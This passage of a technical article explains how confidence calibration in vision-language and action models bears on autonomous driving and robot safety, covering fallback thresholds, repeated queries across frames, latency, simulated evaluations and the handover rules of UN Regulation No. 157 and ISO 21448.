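In the second row, the developer expects an average cost of 1 and gets 10, five times the cost of always falling back. The model in the last row has a larger calibration error, 20 points instead of 9, but the error does no harm because the car would fall back either way. ECE gives the larger error more weight, so it is a poor guide to the cost. A developer should check accuracy among the answers that pass the threshold, and separately among those that just miss it.

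Underconfidence causes the loss in the third row. Over 1,000 such answers, acting every time would lead to five errors and a total loss of 500, whereas falling back every time would lead to a loss of 2,000. On a single answer, needless caution adds at most 2 to the loss here, the amount for one fallback, while misplaced confidence can add up to 98. But the small losses add up if the car falls back at every junction.

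Sudden stops can also cause crashes. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h and can brake equally hard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car covers about 21 meters before it starts to slow, so a driver who follows at 15 meters will hit the car in front. If a hard stop has a 3% chance of causing a collision with a loss of 100, the expected loss of the fallback rises from 2 to 5 and the threshold falls to 0.95. Slowing gently from further away would reduce the expected loss, so the car could be more cautious.

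The rule also assumes that the fallback prevents all the harm from a wrong answer. If it prevents only half, falling back when the answer is wrong gains the car 50 instead of 100, and the threshold is 1 − 2/50, or 0.96. Some vehicles have a better fallback than others. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a VLM chooses an emergency maneuver for a ship, and the ship holds its position if the VLM takes too long or repeated votes end in a tie. A car in the fast lane of a highway can't safely stop there.

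A ratio of 50 to 1 also understates how much worse an error is than the fallback when the question is about pedestrians. If the penalty for an error were 10,000 and the penalty for the fallback were still 2, the threshold would be 0.9998. A model that outputs its confidence in whole percentages can't produce that number. To be 95% sure that answers above the threshold were that reliable, a developer would need about 15,000 independent answers without an error, compared with about 150 for a threshold of 0.98.

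### Missing a pedestrian and imagining one

A single confidence threshold for every answer doesn't account for how much worse some errors are than others. If a car drives on because the model missed a pedestrian, someone may die, whereas braking for a pedestrian who isn't there usually delays the car by a few seconds.

Let q be the chance that someone is about to cross. Using the same numbers, a missed pedestrian costs 100 and needless braking costs 2. Braking when someone really is about to cross costs nothing extra. The car should brake if:

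q × 100 > (1 − q) × 2, which means q > 2 / 102, or about 2%

A model that puts the chance at 30% would answer "no" with 70% confidence. A planner that receives only the "no" might drive on when the car should clearly brake. The planner therefore also needs the probability, which has to be accurate near 2%. If the model gives 1% when the true chance is 5%, the planner would drive on, with an expected loss of 5, when braking would have an expected loss of 1.9.

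Besides the rules described earlier, Marques and colleagues tested a safety monitor rule that treated the VLM's own scores as accurate probabilities. This would have been the natural choice if the scores were well calibrated. Against the same 90% target, the rule flagged only 20.1% of unsafe paths with Qwen3-VL-8B and 78.1% with Cosmos-Reason2-8B.

Whether the full method's many false alarms are worthwhile depends on how common unsafe paths are. The table applies the penalties of 100 and 2 to the paper's results with Qwen. This calculation is not from the paper, and it assumes that both rates stay the same as unsafe paths become rarer.

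| Share of paths that are unsafe | Never brake | Brake on the VLM's own answer | Brake on the full method's alarm | Always brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, as in the test | 16.2 | 15.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The full method has the lowest expected loss only when roughly 1% to 8% of paths are unsafe. Above that range, braking every time would be better, and below it, the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of preventing collisions. Ordinary driving is probably well below that range, so a monitor for everyday use would need far fewer false alarms or a much milder response than braking. The calculation also treats every frame as a separate decision, whereas a real car would brake once for a series of similar frames. Marques and colleagues scored alarms on recorded frames, so no car acted on them.

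### Asking again in the next frame

A camera supplies many frames per second, so a car may be able to reduce errors by asking the same question about several frames and taking a majority vote. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent across frames, a vote over three frames is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Errors on neighboring frames are rarely independent, though. Suppose that low sun or a hidden object makes the model wrong in every frame of 8% of scenes, and that it is wrong on a random 2.2% of frames in the others. Its overall error rate is again 10%, but the vote over three frames lowers it only to 8.1%, and more frames could not bring it below 8%. With a penalty of 100 per error, acting on the vote incurs an average penalty of 8.1, four times that of the fallback.

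Asking the same question repeatedly can make the car less safe. If software treats two "clear" answers at 0.90 as independent evidence and starts from even odds, it multiplies 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and gets 81 to 1, a confidence of 0.988, which passes the 0.98 threshold. If any misreading would affect both answers, the true chance that "clear" is correct is still about 0.90.

A new question helps more when the evidence has changed, for example because the car is closer or a truck has moved. Another option is to vary the model and the image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) combines hazard votes from two models, each given the original frame and its mirror image. The system can abstain if the votes split two to two. Mirroring may expose a bias toward one side of the picture, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the camera didn't capture.

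### The time a confidence estimate takes

A confidence score is useful only if it arrives while the car can still stop. A car at 50 km/h needs about 24 meters to stop if it brakes at a moderate 4 meters per second squared, and it travels another 13.9 meters for every second it waits for the model before braking. The table uses the times that Park and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B on a data-center processor.

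| Method | Time per answer | Distance covered while waiting | Shortest distance at which to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 s | 8 m | 32 m |
| VAUQ | 0.73 s | 10 m | 34 m |
| Semantic entropy | 7.05 s | 98 m | 122 m |
| VL-Uncertainty | 13.6 s | 189 m | 213 m |

A slow method therefore has to use a worse image. A traffic light 122 meters away appears only about a quarter as wide as one at 32 meters, so its color may be unreadable. The answer may also be out of date. If a light stays red for 30 seconds and the camera captures it at a random moment in that period, it has a 24% chance of changing within the next 7.05 seconds. Even confidence that was perfectly calibrated for the image would then be too high for the light's current state.

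Smaller models can be much faster. *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) uses a text-only language model with half a billion parameters to check planned maneuvers. The model takes a median of 32.7 milliseconds on a laptop graphics processor, within a planning cycle of 100 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to turn the video into text. Yao and colleagues' small driving model calculates probabilities for ten actions before it writes its explanation, so the planner doesn't have to wait for the text.

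A car can also query a slow model only when the answer could change what the car does. If the car's first answer has a true 90% chance of being right, the car should fall back, at a penalty of 2. With a perfect slow model, it would need the fallback in only 10% of cases, for an average penalty of 0.2. Querying the slow model is therefore worth up to 1.8, minus the penalty for waiting. If the car has to stop anyway because the vehicle ahead is braking, the query is worth nothing, however uncertain the first answer is.

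Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, built a system on this principle. It creates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path in each, and estimates how much the plan would improve if the true version were known. It calls a large cloud model only if the expected gain justifies the delay, and the onboard planner keeps control throughout. In the CARLA simulator, it made 50% fewer unnecessary calls than a system that called at fixed intervals, and its success rate was more than 6% higher. The estimate still depends on realistic versions of the scene. If the perception system is overconfident and leaves out the version with a pedestrian, the estimate will give little reason to call the cloud model.

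### Calibration in models that output actions

A VLA's confidence is about an action, and a tester can't always judge a single action right or wrong. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore compare confidence with whether the whole task succeeds. They tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. Each of the four task groups had 500 trials.

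Their models output actions as tokens. OpenVLA, for example, uses seven tokens per action, one for each dimension of the robot's movement, including the gripper. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a confidence score. If six tokens had a probability of 0.90 and the gripper's had 0.50, confidence would be 0.84. Most of the tests used the score from before the robot's first movement, when a warning would be most useful.

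Higher success rates went with better Brier scores. They also tended to go with lower ECE for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but the pattern was less clear for UniVLA and NORA. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the compressed action tokens in UniVLA and NORA may be less closely tied to success. Low calibration error in one VLA is therefore weak evidence that another is well calibrated.

OpenVLA's calibration also changed during a task, improving sharply until about halfway through, then leveling off or getting worse. The difference in confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be largest around the middle. Late in a failed trial, the model can still give its next movement a high probability even if the robot has knocked over a bottle and cannot recover. Averaging confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better, as the improved Brier score indicated, but generally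 made ECE worse.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate how a robot could use this pattern when placing a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task while the gripper was close to an object. In one trial, this rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle down. In another, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule also failed in some trials, and they present it only as a demonstration.

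They also tried averaging confidence over different wordings of the instruction:

1. A language model writes 20 versions of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl".
2. The VLA calculates its confidence for each version.
3. The program averages the 20 values.
4. The robot still follows the original instruction, and the program discards the other actions.

This lowered ECE in five of six combinations of model and task group, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. In a separate test, ECE differed by up to a factor of two between the dimensions of movement. Fitting Platt scaling to each dimension separately worked better than using one correction for all of them, lowering ECE by almost 20% in some cases. A car might need different corrections for steering and braking.

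Several differences limit how far these results apply to cars. A robot arm can often pause above a bottle and look again, but a car in traffic keeps moving. The researchers knew how long each trial lasted, so they could identify its midpoint afterward, whereas a drive has no obvious midpoint or single moment of success. Rewording "turn left at the junction" might reduce sensitivity to language, but it adds no evidence about a hidden cyclist. The method for reading confidence doesn't work directly on models that calculate a path without action tokens, such as the one in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*. Zollo and Zemel warn against treating the results as evidence of real-world safety because they used only simulated tasks and their models had mostly trained on similar ones.

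### Tests of confidence in a driving loop

A direct test would run the same car through the same scenes twice, once using the VLM's confidence to decide when to fall back and once without it, and compare collisions and needless stops. The closest studies used simulators or recorded drives, and there is no known road test of this kind.

Xu and Sankar's model receives text descriptions of other vehicles' positions and movements, then chooses one of five labels: yield, block, merge, pass or uncertain. A program subtracts the model's confidence in the label from 1 and adds a score for how far the label conflicts with the planned movement. It smooths the total over time and corrects the plan if the result exceeds a threshold.

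The original version treated "uncertain" as half a conflict. If the model chose that label with 0.90 confidence, the score was 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, above the threshold of 0.55. This rule caused all nine false interventions in about six minutes of normal driving. The revised version counted "uncertain" as no conflict and stopped that label from triggering a correction by itself. It also lowered the threshold to 0.35 and required the score to fall below 0.25 before an intervention ended. False interventions fell from 1.54 to 0.34 per minute, which would still be about 20 per hour.

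On a recording of a real accident, the system corrected the plan about 166 milliseconds before the car would have left its lane corridor. It did so in all ten replays, but it made identical decisions each time, so the replays amount to a single test. The researchers also used a substitute planner because they didn't have the original car's software.

The language model's contribution is less certain. Its ECE was 0.008 on held-out data, but it correctly identified 23% of merging vehicles and 5% of yielding ones. On one set of vehicle tracks, a simple geometric rule used without the model detected more than three times as many conflicts at the same false-alarm rate.

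*PRIMA* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM's stated confidence to choose between paths in the nuPlan simulator. The VLM receives a top-down drawing and a text description of the scene, proposes several actions, and rates its confidence that each will be safe, efficient and comfortable. A planner creates paths for the actions and selects one by combining path quality with the VLM's rating. A paired experiment tests how much the ratings help. The planner always selects a path, so the ratings influence the car's action but don't make it abstain. The drawing is made from recorded object positions, so the VLM doesn't have to interpret images degraded by fog or a dirty camera.

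In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), cars send each other text messages about detected objects, with a calibrated confidence for each detection. This could help when a truck hides something from one car that another can see. In simulated scenes, the system raised the driving score by 31% and lowered decision uncertainty by 61%. The drop in uncertainty is a benefit only if the decisions also became more accurate, since overconfidence lowers uncertainty too.

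*Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (2026) includes a comparison method that asks a VLM for help when the perception system is unsure about an unknown object. The method does not use confidence to decide whether to trust the VLM's reply.

A good driving score alone wouldn't show that a confidence rule works. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* reports a simulated highway test in which a policy that always took the same action beat a scripted controller on every measure. Testers should therefore compare any confidence rule with simple policies, such as always slowing down or ignoring the VLM.

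### Rules on handing over control

If the fallback is a human driver, the car has to issue its takeover request early enough for the driver to respond. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the approval of passenger cars with an automated lane keeping system, which can drive while the person at the wheel does something else. According to UNECE's introduction to the text, the regulation requires the car's own displays to suspend any other activity, such as a film, as soon as the car issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over.

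The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a revision in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, emergency vehicles and data collection. It also added provisions on minimal risk maneuvers, which bring the car to a safer state if the driver doesn't respond. The site reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed changes to how manufacturers show that their safety management continues to comply.

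At 130 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to take over covers about 180 meters. If a VLM's confidence dropped only 50 meters before a hazard, the driver would have too little time to take over, even if that confidence were perfectly calibrated at that point. The regulation applies to the lane keeping system, so it would not cover a VLM used only to chat with passengers. If the VLM's confidence helped determine when to issue a transition demand, overconfidence could delay the demand and underconfidence could cause many needless ones.

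ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance isn't good enough for the situation. A VLM that confidently answers "no pedestrian" in thick fog would be a hazard of the second kind, because every component may be working as designed. A carmaker can't tell from the standard's purpose alone how large a calibration error is acceptable. It would still have to choose a penalty for each possible outcome, derive a confidence threshold, and measure how often answers above that threshold are wrong in the conditions where the car will drive.
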